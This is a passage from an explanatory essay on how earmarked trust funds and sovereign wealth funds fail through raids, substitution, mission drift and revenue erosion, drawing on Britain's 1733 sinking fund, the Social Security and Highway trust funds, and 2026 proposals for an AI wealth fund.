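# What happened to earmarked trust funds and sovereign wealth funds, and what it implies for AI dividends

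## What are earmarked funds and sovereign wealth funds, and how can they fail?

Governments pay for most of what they do from one main account, the general fund, which a legislature can spend on anything it approves. Sometimes a legislature instead reserves a stream of revenue by law for a stated purpose, for example a fuel tax for roads or a payroll tax for pensions. This is usually called earmarking, and an account that holds such revenue is an earmarked fund. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of financial assets, which governments often build up from oil or other resource revenue. In both cases the government sets money aside now to pay for something later, but the two kinds of fund hold quite different things, which affects how they can fail.

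### How a federal trust fund works

Most of the US government's large earmarked funds are federal trust funds, which are budget accounts that link a dedicated tax to a spending programme. The best-known example is Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits. Workers and employers pay a payroll tax, the Treasury credits the receipts to the programme's trust funds, and the programme pays benefits from them. When a year's receipts exceed spending, the balance grows, and the programme can spend the surplus later.

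The law generally requires a trust fund to put its balance into Treasury securities. The Treasury takes the cash, spends it on other government business, and owes the fund the money with interest. The White House's *Trust Funds and Federal Funds* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, describes these securities as legal claims on the Treasury, similar to those held by outside investors. It also says they add nothing to the government's balance sheet as a whole, because the fund's asset is the Treasury's liability. So when a fund cashes in a security, the programme has clear legal authority to spend, but the Treasury still has to find the cash by taxing, borrowing or cutting something else.

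In fiscal year 2025, 35 per cent of federal receipts went into trust funds, which ended the year with a combined balance of $6.28 trillion. They ran a surplus of $96 billion, but only because the Treasury credited them with $195 billion of interest. The funds also draw on money other than dedicated taxes. Besides the interest, more than $1 trillion of their income that year came from other parts of the government, including about $550 billion that the general fund paid towards Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans.

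The word "trust" is misleading here. In a private trust, a trustee holds property for a beneficiary and must follow the terms of the trust document (Congressional Research Service, 2010). A beneficiary can go to court if the trustee uses the money for something else. The government owns the assets of most federal trust funds, and Congress can change the tax, the payments or the purpose by passing a law. A retiree can claim the benefits that current law provides, but can't hold Congress to the terms of an older law. *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, makes the same point about trust fund status in general. The White House calls the label "in many cases, arbitrary". For example, one life insurance fund for veterans is a trust fund, while a similar one is not. The nearest federal equivalent to a private trust is a deposit fund, which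 the government looks after for somebody else and leaves out of the budget.

### How a sovereign wealth fund differs

A sovereign wealth fund mostly holds assets outside its own government, such as company shares, foreign bonds and property. If the government needs cash, the fund can sell some of these assets to private buyers or pass on the dividends, so the Treasury doesn't have to raise taxes to repay its own debt. US federal trust funds almost never work this way. The White House cites the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust, which invests for railroad pensions, as a rare case that may buy shares. At the state level, Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have had wealth funds for decades and have used them mainly for education.

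The principal of a wealth fund is the money the government intends to keep invested. The earnings are the dividends, interest and gains in value that the principal produces. A payout rule sets how much the government may withdraw each year. Under a percent-of-market-value draw, for example, the government may withdraw a fixed percentage of the fund's value, usually averaged over several years.

Suppose a fund has been worth a steady $2 billion and its rule lets the government withdraw 5 per cent of its average value over the past five years, or $100 million a year. If markets then fall by a quarter, the fund is worth $1.5 billion, but the five-year average is still $1.9 billion, so the next payout is $95 million. Without averaging, it would be $75 million. Averaging gives the government time to adjust, but it doesn't make a 5 per cent payout sustainable. If the investments earn 4 per cent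 a year after inflation, the fund loses roughly 1 per cent of its real value every year, even if the government follows the rule.

A wealth fund also differs from a private trust. The state owns the assets, citizens usually have no share they could sell or sue over, and a later government can often change the payout rule.

### The commitment problem

A legislature usually sets up a fund like this because it expects later legislators to want the money for something else. Voters may also accept a new tax more readily if they believe they know how the money will be spent. But such a fund has a commitment problem, because it relies on future legislators to keep a promise they didn't make. They can usually repeal it, and at some point they will probably have a reason to.

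The legal principle that one legislature cannot bind the next is old. Anthony Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." American law has a similar principle, which *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes and then questions. The main exception is a constitution, because amending one normally takes more than an ordinary majority.

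So ordinary law can only discourage a government from breaking its commitment to a fund. Reeves (2015), in *Ulysses goes to Washington*, calls this a "reputational" commitment, which the government may lawfully break but often suffers politically for breaking. Reeves also cites a test from work on carbon policy, under which a commitment is credible only if there is less to gain from breaking it than from keeping it. Other things equal, a promise therefore gets harder to keep as the fund grows, because there is more to gain by breaking it.

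*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) points out that no legal barrier protects Social Security from repeal. The programme has lasted because it created a large group of people with a reason to defend it. Roosevelt seems to have intended this, and reportedly said that because of the payroll tax "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. The remark first appeared in print in 1958, well after his death, and *Luther Gulick Memorandum re*, a note by the Social Security Administration's historian, examines its origin.

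*Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines trust funds including those for Social Security, highways and the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Patashnik treats budgeting as a kind of contracting, in which politicians make pledges to each other and to voters, and argues that officeholders have used trust funds mainly to reduce political uncertainty and bind politicians far into the future. Patashnik concludes from the case studies that these promises have value even though any law can be repealed, and that they still leave today's politicians with meaningful choices. Trust funds let a programme's supporters appeal to moral rights, and they often shelter the programme from ordinary budget control. But they have been a poor way to save, since they made politicians honour long-term promises without setting aside the economic resources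 to pay for them. They worked best when keeping the promise already suited the people in office.

A fund can therefore work well as a promise but poorly as a way to save, so it's worth assessing the two separately.

Public support for a purpose doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will create a fund for it. In 1980 Congress accepted President Jimmy Carter's proposal for a windfall profits tax on oil companies but refused to dedicate the revenue to an Energy Security Trust Fund, preferring to keep its discretion over the spending. A Harris survey that Patashnik cites had found 85 per cent of respondents in favour of the proposal and 10 per cent against.

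### Four ways a fund can fail

To see how the failures differ, suppose a state has been spending $60 million a year from its general fund on replacing lead water pipes. It then introduces a hotel tax that raises $100 million a year and earmarks all of it for the pipes. Residents now expect $160 million of pipe work a year.

A raid means taking money from a fund for something outside its stated purpose. For example, in a recession the legislature might move $40 million of the hotel tax from the pipe programme to prison salaries. The programme would keep $60 million, and anyone who read the budget could see the transfer.

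Substitution is harder to see. The legislature spends all $100 million of the hotel tax on pipes, as the law requires, but cuts the $60 million that used to come from the general fund. Total spending on pipes rises from $60 million to $100 million, so the earmark has added only $40 million of work. Auditors of the fund will find nothing wrong. To detect substitution, one has to estimate statistically what the state would have spent without the earmark.

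In mission drift, a fund's purpose gradually widens or changes. "Lead pipes" becomes "water quality", then "water infrastructure", and after ten years $35 million a year is going to storm drains and a marina. Each step may be lawful and even sensible. The line between drift and a raid isn't sharp, because a legislature can raid a fund by first rewriting its purpose.

Revenue erosion happens when the dedicated income shrinks or lapses. Say the legislature keeps the hotel tax at a flat $2 a night, the number of hotel stays doesn't change, and inflation is 3 per cent a year. After twenty years, the $100 million buys only what $55 million bought at the start, even though nobody has taken any of it. If the tax has an expiry date, the income can also end all at once.

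| Annual spending on pipes ($ million) | General fund | Hotel tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| As residents expect | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| After a raid | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| After substitution | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After mission drift | 60 | 65 | 125 |
| After revenue erosion (year 20, in first-year dollars) | 60 | 55 | 115 |

The sizes of the losses in the table are made up, so their ranking means nothing. But the table shows that the largest loss can occur in the one case where the fund's own accounts look perfect.

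A raid can do more lasting damage to a wealth fund than to an earmarked tax. Taking one year's hotel tax removes one year's money for the pipes. But if the $100 million a year came from a $2 billion fund with a 5 per cent payout, and a legislature took $500 million of principal, the payout would fall to $75 million a year until somebody rebuilt the fund.

### The British sinking fund in 1733

A sinking fund is money reserved for paying off debt. Parliament set one up in 1717 and funded it with surpluses from certain taxes. The law required these surpluses to go towards national debts incurred before 25 December 1716, "and to or for no other Use whatever".

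On 23 February 1733 Robert Walpole, the chief minister, asked the House of Commons to take £500,000 from the fund for the year's ordinary spending, on top of the £1 million going to the debt. *The History and Proceedings of the House of Commons* (1742) records the debate. Walpole said that the alternative was a land tax of two shillings in the pound instead of one, and that the government's creditors did not yet want to be repaid. William Pulteney, for the opposition, called the fund a "sacred Deposit" and complained that ministers had been taking pieces of it for years. The fund had already been raided when the previous king died and a large sum went to the royal household's budget. Parliament had also eroded the fund's revenue by abolishing a salt duty that fed it, then bringing the duty back for general spending without restoring the fund's share.

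Walpole's answer was that the fund had been "left subject to the Disposal of Parliament", which could use the money however it judged best for the public. Three days later William Shippen read out the strict wording and argued that Parliament could not divert the money without repealing the law. As a legal defence this gave away most of the case, because Parliament could repeal the law. Shippen had a better argument about reliance: people had bought government debt after 1717 because they trusted the fund. William Yonge replied that the original lenders had lent before the fund existed, so nobody had lent on the strength of it. (The exact words are second-hand at best. The House had cleared its galleries before Shippen spoke.)

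Samuel Sandys made what may be the most useful point for later cases. He argued that an illegal new tax would alarm everyone who had to pay it, but if a government misused the sinking fund, people would keep paying the same lawful taxes and hardly notice. They might even be pleased to avoid a tax they would otherwise have owed. The opposition's attempt to stop the proceedings failed by 245 votes to 135, and the £500,000 then passed without a formal count while Britain was at peace.

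### The proposals of 2026

The same questions now apply to much larger sums. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) values the fund at $7 trillion, more than the combined holdings of all federal trust funds at the end of fiscal 2025. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. It reports that Sanders's bill bans selling the stock and sets a yearly draw of 5 per cent of its average market value, so the bill has a principal and a payout rule. Its purposes are much vaguer. Sanders's office mentions payments of about $1,000 a person to begin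 with, and eventually health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. That list is so broad that a later Congress could redirect a great deal of money and still be within the stated purpose.

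## Was the Social Security trust fund raided?

The law lets the government spend the Social Security trust funds only on benefits and on running the programme, a much narrower purpose than that of the AI fund Sanders proposes. For decades, people have nevertheless accused Congress of raiding the trust funds, because the Treasury spends the cash that comes in. The accusation usually combines three separate claims: that the government stole the money, that the funds' securities are worthless, and that the surpluses paid for other government spending and so added nothing to national saving. The government did not steal the money, and the securities are worth their full value to the programme. But they help the government as a whole only if it saved the surpluses, and economists still disagree about whether it did.

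Social Security has a large fund for retirees and survivors and a smaller one for disabled workers. They are legally separate, but most published figures combine them.

### Following a payroll-tax dollar

An employer pays payroll tax straight into the Treasury's operating account, where it mixes with income taxes and borrowed money. According to *Social Security Trust Fund Cash Flows and Reserves* (Pattison 2015), the Treasury then estimates the day's payroll-tax receipts and credits the trust fund with securities of the same value. The cash goes to whatever the government has to pay for, such as a soldier's salary or a maturing bond. When Social Security pays a retiree, the cash comes out of the same operating account, and the Treasury cancels securities of the same value.

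The trust funds buy and redeem Treasury securities every day. In fiscal 2013 they bought $1,065 billion and redeemed $1,027 billion, and their holdings rose by about $37 billion. So the Treasury was redeeming these securities in large amounts well before the funds began to shrink.

The funds now hold almost entirely special-issue securities, which the Treasury doesn't sell to the public. The law has required the funds to hold federal or federally guaranteed debt since 1935. Until 1960 the Treasury's policy was to buy mainly ordinary marketable bonds for them, and it has added none of those since 1980, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Social Security Trust Funds and the Federal Budget*. The funds can't sell special issues on the open market, but they can redeem them early without a penalty. Unlike ordinary bonds, special issues don't lose value when interest rates rise,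 as the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* points out, and they have the same government guarantee.

The Treasury pays the interest in more securities. Pattison argues that this isn't a bookkeeping trick. The interest came to $106 billion in fiscal 2013, and the Treasury would have had to pay it in cash if outside investors had held the same securities.

Now suppose benefits exceed payroll taxes by $10 billion in some month. The Treasury cancels $10 billion of the fund's securities and, unless Congress raises taxes or cuts spending, borrows the cash from the public. Total federal debt stays the same, because the government now owes investors the $10 billion it used to owe the fund. But debt held by the public rises by $10 billion, and so does the deficit for the government as a whole. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The Relationship Between Social Security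 and Federal Government Deficits and Debt* (2025), Social Security is now adding to both.

### Theft and worthlessness

The Treasury has always honoured the funds' securities and paid interest on them. The agency's historian accepts that the government spends the trust funds on other things "in this indirect sense", but this only means that it has borrowed the funds' money, much as a bank borrows from its depositors. In 1733, by contrast, Parliament simply spent £500,000 of the sinking fund.

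The claim that the securities are worthless is harder to dismiss. In the early 2000s a Cato Institute paper called Social Security's reserve "a fund in name only". Smetters (2003), in *Is the Social Security Trust Fund Worth Anything?*, quotes the columnist Allan Sloan's similar argument that if you save for retirement by writing yourself a $1 million IOU, you still have to find the $1 million when you retire.

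This describes the government's position as a whole fairly well, but not the programme's. Social Security can legally pay benefits only out of its own income and reserves, so each security lets it pay benefits it would otherwise have to cut. In 2025 the programme cost $1,609 billion, and its income apart from interest was about $1,380 billion. Without the securities and the interest on them, it would have fallen about 14 per cent short of its costs.

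Munnell (2005), in *Are the Social Security Trust Funds Meaningful?*, adds that private pension plans also hold Treasury bonds. The Treasury has to find the cash to repay those bonds too, yet most people still think the plans have saved something. So the need to find cash later doesn't show that the trust fund saved nothing. Whether it saved anything depends on whether the original surplus added to the country's savings.

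Smetters separates this question from one about ownership, which budget data can't settle. Some people think the government owes workers the money because it took their taxes on that understanding, whatever it then did with the cash. Others think future taxpayers shouldn't have to honour a deal they never agreed to.

### Borrowing, surpluses and the debt limit in the 1980s

By the early 1980s, high inflation and a weak economy had left the retirement fund short of cash. In 1981 Congress let the retirement, disability and Medicare hospital funds lend to each other, as the Social Security Administration's *Inter-Fund Borrowing Among the Trust Funds* describes. Bruce Schobel, an actuary at the agency, explains that a borrowing fund had to pay the lending fund the interest it would otherwise have earned, and that the law allowed no new loans after 1982.

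The retirement fund borrowed about $17.5 billion in late 1982, mostly from Medicare. Congress later required it to repay the money by the end of 1989, and it finished doing so in 1986. If it had defaulted, the government would in effect have spent hospital insurance money on pensions. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that works on programmes for low-income people, this was the only time the funds had borrowed from each other.

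The loans gave Congress time to pass the 1983 reform. Congress had usually set payroll taxes at about the level needed to pay current benefits. It now set them higher, so that workers would pay part of the cost of the baby boomers' retirement in advance. Nataraj and Shoven (2004), in *Has the Unified Budget Undermined the Federal Government Trust Funds?*, describe the aim as spreading that cost over about 65 years instead of 30. The reserve grew from $14 billion to more than $1.3 trillion in twenty years. Forecasters in the early 1980s expected the reserve to keep the programme solvent until about 2060.

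In 1985 the Treasury came closer to misusing the funds than it had with the 1982 loans. The debt limit caps what the Treasury may owe, including what it owes to the trust funds. When the Treasury reached the limit that September, it could no longer borrow freely from the public. But cancelling $1 of the trust funds' bonds lowered its total debt by $1, which let it sell a new $1 bond to the public for cash. By mid-November it had redeemed $27.9 billion of the funds' long-term bonds early and left $28.2 billion of the funds' money uninvested, according to GAO's *Treasury's Management of Social Security Trust Funds During the Debt Ceiling Crises* (1985).

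Most, but not all, of this went to pay benefits. On 1 November the Treasury redeemed $9.6 billion of bonds when about $5 billion would have covered that day's payments. GAO concluded that some of the Treasury's actions appeared, in hindsight, to have broken the Social Security Act. It said the Treasury had acted "contrary to the statutory scheme" where it used the money for other bills, but that the Treasury secretary had not acted unreasonably in an emergency.

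Congress raised the limit on 14 November. The Treasury reinvested the $28.2 billion at once and later restored $18.5 billion of it to long-term bonds with the same interest rates and maturity dates as the original ones. GAO didn't determine whether the early redemptions had cost the funds any interest.

At a Senate Finance Committee hearing that month, one critic complained that the Treasury had cashed in bonds without first telling Congress or the funds' two public trustees. According to GAO, the Treasury told Congress on 22 October, after the September redemptions but before the biggest ones. The trustees could have done little anyway, because the law doesn't give them the duties of a private trustee.

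GAO (1986) warned that banning early redemptions, an obvious remedy, might leave the Treasury unable to pay benefits in another crisis. GAO's *Social Security Trust Funds* (1995) confirmed that the Treasury followed its normal rules for the Social Security funds during the 1995 debt-limit crisis.

### Did the surpluses add to saving?

The Treasury always spends the cash from a Social Security surplus, so the spending doesn't show whether the government saved anything. That depends on how the rest of the budget would have looked without the surplus.

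Suppose Congress plans to run a $300 billion deficit in the rest of the government, and Social Security then has a $100 billion surplus. If Congress sticks to its plan, the Treasury borrows only $200 billion from the public, so the surplus reduces that borrowing by $100 billion. But Congress might see the combined deficit of $200 billion, decide that $300 billion is acceptable, and cut income taxes by $100 billion. The Treasury then borrows $300 billion from the public, as it would have without the surplus. The trust fund receives $100 billion of securities either way, so its accounts can't show whether the surplus reduced borrowing from the public.

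The combined total in this example is the unified budget. In the late 1960s the government published three measures of its balance, and the projected deficit for fiscal 1968 was $2.1 billion, $4.3 billion or $8.1 billion, depending on the measure. A presidential commission recommended a single measure, the unified budget, and Lyndon Johnson first used it in January 1968. By that measure, the 1969 budget had a surplus of $3.2 billion, but without Social Security it would have had a deficit of $507 million.

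The Treasury handled payroll taxes as it had before, but politicians now set their targets for a total that included Social Security, which had large surpluses after 1983. In 1990 Congress excluded the programme from the official budget totals, under a law quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Trust Funds and the Budget*. This had limited effect on budget debates because people still use the unified total, which summarises how much the government is borrowing from financial markets, as the same agency's *Social Security and the Federal Budget* explains.

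Smetters tested whether Congress spent the surpluses by comparing Social Security's annual balance with the balance of the rest of the budget from 1949 to 2002. In simplified form, the equation is:

*rest-of-budget surplus = a + b × Social Security surplus + controls + error*

If *b* is 0, an extra dollar of Social Security surplus doesn't change the rest of the budget, and the government saves it. If *b* is −1, the rest of the budget worsens by a dollar and the government saves nothing. If *b* is below −1, public debt ends up higher than it would have been without the surplus. The controls include the size of the economy, wages and a time trend.

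With all the controls, Smetters estimated *b* at −2.76, which means that each extra dollar of surplus went with $1.76 of extra public debt. Smetters offers a model to explain such a large number, in which two parties compete for voters who don't realise that the reported budget balance already includes Social Security.

The government was also building up its military and civil service pension funds in the 1980s. Nataraj and Shoven suspected that the figure was too large because an equation with only Social Security in it could pick up the effects of those funds too. They combined all the federal trust funds and found a smaller offset. They also ran a version without the interest the Treasury pays the funds, since that is a transfer inside the government.

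| Study | Surplus | Years | Change in the rest of the budget per extra $1 of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smetters | Social Security | 1949–2002 | −$2.76 |
| Nataraj and Shoven | All trust funds | 1949–2003 | −$1.54 |
| Nataraj and Shoven | All trust funds, without interest | 1949–2003 | −$1.44 |
| Nataraj and Shoven | All trust funds | Before 1970 | +$0.34 (not statistically significant) |
| Nataraj and Shoven | All trust funds | 1970–2003 | −$2.49 |

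The 95 per cent confidence interval for the $1.54 estimate runs from $0.56 to $2.53. So even if the method is sound, the result is consistent with the government saving almost half of each dollar, or saving none of it and borrowing more as well.

Both papers blame the unified budget because the offset appears only in the data from 1970 onwards. The later data do look different, but the early period is weak evidence that the government used to save its surpluses. It covers about twenty years, in which the trust funds mostly ran close to balance. The estimate of +$0.34 has a standard error of $0.81, so a full dollar-for-dollar offset is within its margin of error. Comparing two periods also can't separate the effect of the unified budget from that of other changes after 1970, such as the budget process Congress set up in 1974.

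A more basic problem with inferring cause from these figures is that the big surpluses began just after the tax cuts and defence build-up of the early 1980s, which had their own causes. Smetters dropped the years 1981 to 1988 and still got an estimate of −2.45. He also pointed out that recessions hurt both balances at once, which should make a negative result harder to find. Those are reasonable defences, but without any controls the estimate is +0.52 and not statistically significant, so the result depends heavily on which controls are right.

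Smetters argues that the direction of causation matters little, because either way politicians were using one surplus to hide a deficit elsewhere. But it matters a lot for whether the surpluses increased saving. If Congress kept payroll taxes high partly because the rest of the budget was in deficit, the two balances would move in opposite directions, but the payroll taxes would still have reduced borrowing from the public.

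Hungerford (2009), in *The Social Security Surplus and Public Saving*, re-examined the question and found no evidence that the surpluses had affected the rest of the budget. This counts against the claim that a large offset is well established. It doesn't prove that the government saved every dollar, because a study with so few years of data could easily miss a real effect.

Munnell thinks nobody can settle the question, and notes critics' complaint that the regressions are extremely sensitive to the choice of variables and period. Munnell relies instead on the political history. Congress and two presidents agreed on large deficit-reduction packages in 1990, 1993 and 1997, and Munnell doubts that they would have tried any harder to cut deficits without the Social Security surpluses. If so, the surpluses probably added a good deal to saving before 2000, and less after it. Mariger, a Treasury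 economist, reviewed thirty years of the same budget politics in *Prefunding Social Security Benefits to Achieve Intergenerational Fairness* (2008) and saw a "substantial probability" that the rest of the budget had largely offset the surpluses.

Evidence from other governments partly supports the sceptics. In *Pension Reform and Saving*, Bosworth and Burtless (2004) found that in national social insurance systems, larger deficits elsewhere in the budget offset 60 to 100 per cent of the money that pension funds built up. US states didn't behave this way with their employees' pension funds. Bosworth and Burtless partly attribute this to how carefully states separate pension money from their other budgets. They also suggest that states have more reason to be careful, because they compete for cheap credit and their taxpayers can move away.

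The economist Peter Diamond suggested another way the surpluses might have raised saving. Higher payroll taxes fall mostly on people who save little. If those taxes allow income taxes to be lower, better-off people may save the difference. Nataraj and Shoven tested this and found that an extra dollar of surplus might raise personal saving by 56 to 66 cents. They didn't consider the evidence strong, and only one of their two estimates was statistically significant.

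Some offset therefore seems likely, but one of well over a dollar for every dollar is hard to believe, and nobody has measured the true figure precisely.

### The lockbox proposals

In the late 1990s the rest of the budget moved into surplus as well, and politicians in both parties promised to stop spending Social Security money. *Social Security Reform and National Saving in an Era of Budget Surpluses* (2000) describes plans in Congress and the Clinton administration to balance the budget without counting Social Security, an approach popularly called a "lockbox". The House passed lockbox bills in 1999 and 2000 that would have let members object to budgets that relied on the Social Security surplus, but none became law.

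The Treasury would still have taken the payroll taxes, issued securities, and used the cash to pay off public debt, so no lockbox would have held any cash. The Clinton plan would also have given the trust fund an extra credit for surpluses saved this way, which experts from both parties called double counting. Smetters notes that the credit made sense only if the government would otherwise have spent the money, so the administration seemed to concede the critics' point.

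Congress soon gave in to the temptation to use the Social Security surplus. In 2000 the Congressional Budget Office projected surpluses large enough to pay off all publicly held debt. A recession and the tax cuts of 2001 followed. By 2003 Social Security was running a surplus of $162 billion while the rest of the government ran a deficit of about $361 billion, and Congress cut taxes again. A lockbox law might have made this more embarrassing, but the same majority could have repealed it. Munnell suggests that the funds could instead buy assets outside the government, as Canada's pension system and Norway's oil fund do, so that a surplus would no longer be an easy source of cash for the Treasury.

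### What workers own

Workers don't own the securities, or even the benefits that the securities will pay for. The Supreme Court decided this in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, had paid Social Security taxes for nearly two decades and began to draw a pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. A 1954 law ended benefits for people deported on such grounds, so the government stopped his pension.

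Nestor argued that the government had taken his property. The court ruled against him five to four. It reasoned that Congress must be able to adjust the programme as conditions change, and that a doctrine of "accrued property rights" would prevent this. Congress had also reserved the power to alter or repeal any part of the 1935 act. The Constitution still forbids a wholly arbitrary denial of benefits, but that is weak protection, because the court accepted that Congress could cut off a man who had paid his taxes and whose party membership had been legal at the time.

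### The position in 2026

The combined reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020. They fell from $2.721 trillion to $2.561 trillion during 2025, according to the Social Security Trustees, who expect the programme to run a deficit in every year of their 75-year projection. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) reports that the Trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032. The programme could then pay only 78 per cent of scheduled retirement benefits. The disability fund is financially sound. If Congress merged the two funds, the combined fund would last until 2034, and the programme could then pay about 83 per cent of scheduled benefits.

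These projections are sensitive to assumptions about births, immigration and wages. This year the trustees cut their long-run fertility assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which accounts for more than half of the increase in the programme's long-term shortfall. They also now expect productivity and earnings to grow faster, which offsets some of the increase.

To keep the combined programme solvent for 75 years, Congress would immediately have to raise the payroll tax by 4.25 percentage points or cut all benefits by about 25 per cent. If it waits until 2034, the figures rise to 4.9 points or 28.5 per cent. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) calculates that by 2034 Congress couldn't restore solvency even by paying new claimants nothing. Removing the cap on earnings subject to payroll tax would once have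 closed the whole gap, but would now close only about half of it.

About 71 million people receive benefits, and about 185 million workers pay in and expect to receive them later. Roosevelt seems to have wanted a large group with a reason to defend the programme, and this group has been very good at protecting benefits. When the trustees published their projections in June, the chief executive of AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, said that "no family should see any cuts", according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026).

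Solvency is much harder to defend in this way. Benefit cuts and tax increases hurt people who notice them at once. Delay hurts nobody yet, because the reserve covers the shortfall, and most of its cost will fall on people who are now young or not yet paying in. So a large reserve also lets Congress put off the decision. Congress passed the 1983 reform when the retirement fund was nearly empty and had already borrowed from Medicare.

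The same group can also weaken the fund by winning something for itself. Some retirees pay income tax on their benefits, and the trust funds receive that money. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 reduced this tax, partly through a temporary extra deduction for people over 65. The committee attributes about a quarter of this year's worsening in the long-term shortfall to the act. Many retirees gained from this revenue erosion, so they had little reason to oppose it.

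Congress will probably not allow a sudden 22 per cent cut in 2032, given how many voters it would hurt. It could raise payroll taxes, phase in smaller benefits, or pay the difference from the general fund, as it has repeatedly done for roads. Using the general fund would be the easiest to agree on, because no particular group would see itself paying. But it would remove the kind of deadline that forced Congress to act in 1983.

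## Why does the Highway Trust Fund now depend on general revenue?

In September 2008 the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for most federal spending on roads, was about to run out of cash, and Congress gave it $8 billion from the general fund. Congress has topped it up eight more times since then. Congress created the fund so that drivers would pay for the roads they use, but taxes on road users now cover only about 60 per cent of its spending. The shortfall arose because Congress has kept the same per-gallon fuel tax since 1993 while promising more and more money for roads and public transport, not because anyone took the fund's money for other uses.

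### The 1956 bargain

*Funding and Financing Highways and Public Transportation* (Kirk and Mallett, 2023) explains that the Hoover administration introduced a federal fuel tax of 1 cent a gallon in 1932 to reduce the deficit, and that later governments raised it to help pay for wars. In 1956 Congress raised the tax from 2 cents to 3 to fund the Interstate Highway System, and created the Highway Trust Fund to hold the revenue from this and other taxes on road users.

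This arrangement follows the user-pays principle, under which the people who use a public service pay for it, in proportion to their use if possible. The tax on fuel was always a proxy for a tax on driving. *The Last Exit* (Davis and Higgins, 2026) points out that taxing fuel as it leaves the refinery is much easier than taxing journeys all over the country.

The bargain held for fifty years. From 1957 to 2006 road users paid $676.0 billion in taxes and the trust fund spent $682.6 billion, with interest more than covering the difference. The trust fund borrowed from the general fund twice and repaid both loans with interest. These figures come from *Statement of Jeff Davis, Senior Fellow, Eno Center for Transportation* (2025), a think-tank researcher's testimony to a House subcommittee. Driving grew by an average 3.2 per cent a year over the same period, so revenue rose even when the tax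 rate didn't. Congress also raised the gasoline tax four times, to 18.3 cents a gallon.

Davis describes a federal trust fund as "a visibility exercise, not a fiduciary relationship". The Highway Trust Fund makes it easy to compare what drivers pay in taxes with what the government spends on roads, but unlike a private trust, it gives drivers no right to have those taxes spent on roads.

### Withholding, deficit reduction and the 1998 law

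Presidents withheld highway money long before the fund ran short. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson's administration held back about $1.1 billion to slow inflation, and Richard Nixon's later did the same on a larger scale. The money stayed in the fund, but withholding it lowered total federal spending, and after 1968 an unspent highway balance improved the unified budget just as a Social Security surplus did. Missouri's highway commission sued, and in 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that the administration couldn't withhold the state's money for reasons unrelated to the highway programme. The following year Congress restricted such withholding across the whole budget.

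Congress then used some of the fuel tax itself to reduce the deficit. In 1990 it raised the gasoline tax by 5 cents and sent half of the increase to the general fund. In 1993 it added another 4.3 cents and sent all of that to the general fund. It redirected the 1990 money to the Highway Trust Fund in 1995 and the 1993 money in 1997. These weren't raids either, because the fund had never owned the new revenue. But drivers were paying a fuel tax that didn't fund roads, which broke the user-pays principle. The 4.3 cents added in 1993 is now the only permanent part of the tax. The rest expires on 30 September 2028 unless Congress renews it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Highway Trust Fund Accounts* (2026).

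In 1998 the fund's supporters won a law to stop the government from leaving highway money unspent to make the budget look better. The law guaranteed a level of highway spending, which would rise or fall if the fund's receipts came in above or below the forecast. In exchange, the supporters gave up about $8 billion of the fund's balance and its future interest.

In practice, the formula linking highway spending to revenue only raised spending. It added about $9 billion from 2000 to 2002. After a recession reduced receipts, the formula would have cut spending for 2003 by more than $4 billion, but Congress cancelled this first decrease. The fund might have stayed solvent if Congress had let spending fall with revenue as well as rise with it.

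### What happened to the tax

A tax of 18.3 cents a gallon raises more money only if people buy more gallons. Davis calculates that driving has grown by only about 0.5 per cent a year since 2007, and the number of taxed gallons by 0.3 per cent.

Better fuel economy accounts for part of the difference. A typical car burned about 7 gallons per 100 miles in the mid-1960s and burns about 4 today. In 2023 the average smaller light vehicle (a car, or an SUV of similar length) travelled 11,026 miles on 447 gallons, so its owner paid about $82 in federal gasoline tax. At 1960s fuel economy, the owner would have paid about $141 for the same driving.

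Inflation has done as much damage. Kirk and Mallett calculate that the 18.3-cent tax would have had to rise to just over 37 cents by late 2022 to keep up with consumer prices since 1993. So the $82 buys about half of what it would have bought in 1993. Construction costs have risen faster than other prices, so the loss is larger when measured in miles of road.

Electric vehicles, whose owners pay no fuel tax, add to the fund's shortfall but didn't cause it. Davis notes that the fund first ran short when Tesla had just begun to deliver its first few dozen cars. In early 2025, Davis estimated that by 2035 user taxes would fall about $50 billion a year short of spending if electric vehicles spread as official forecasts then assumed, and about $40 billion short if no one bought another electric vehicle.

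Between 2015 and 2024 the fund's tax receipts rose by 4 per cent, from $40.8 billion to $42.5 billion, while its spending rose by 36 per cent, from $51.8 billion to $70.6 billion. Davis considers the rise in spending the bigger problem of recent years. But most of the long-run growth in highway spending has gone on higher prices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026), the highway money that Congress guaranteed fell from about $92 billion in 2005 to $71 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars adjusted for construction costs.

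### Promising more than the tax would raise

Congress could for years ignore the gap between the highway programme's spending and its revenue because of the way the programme commits money.

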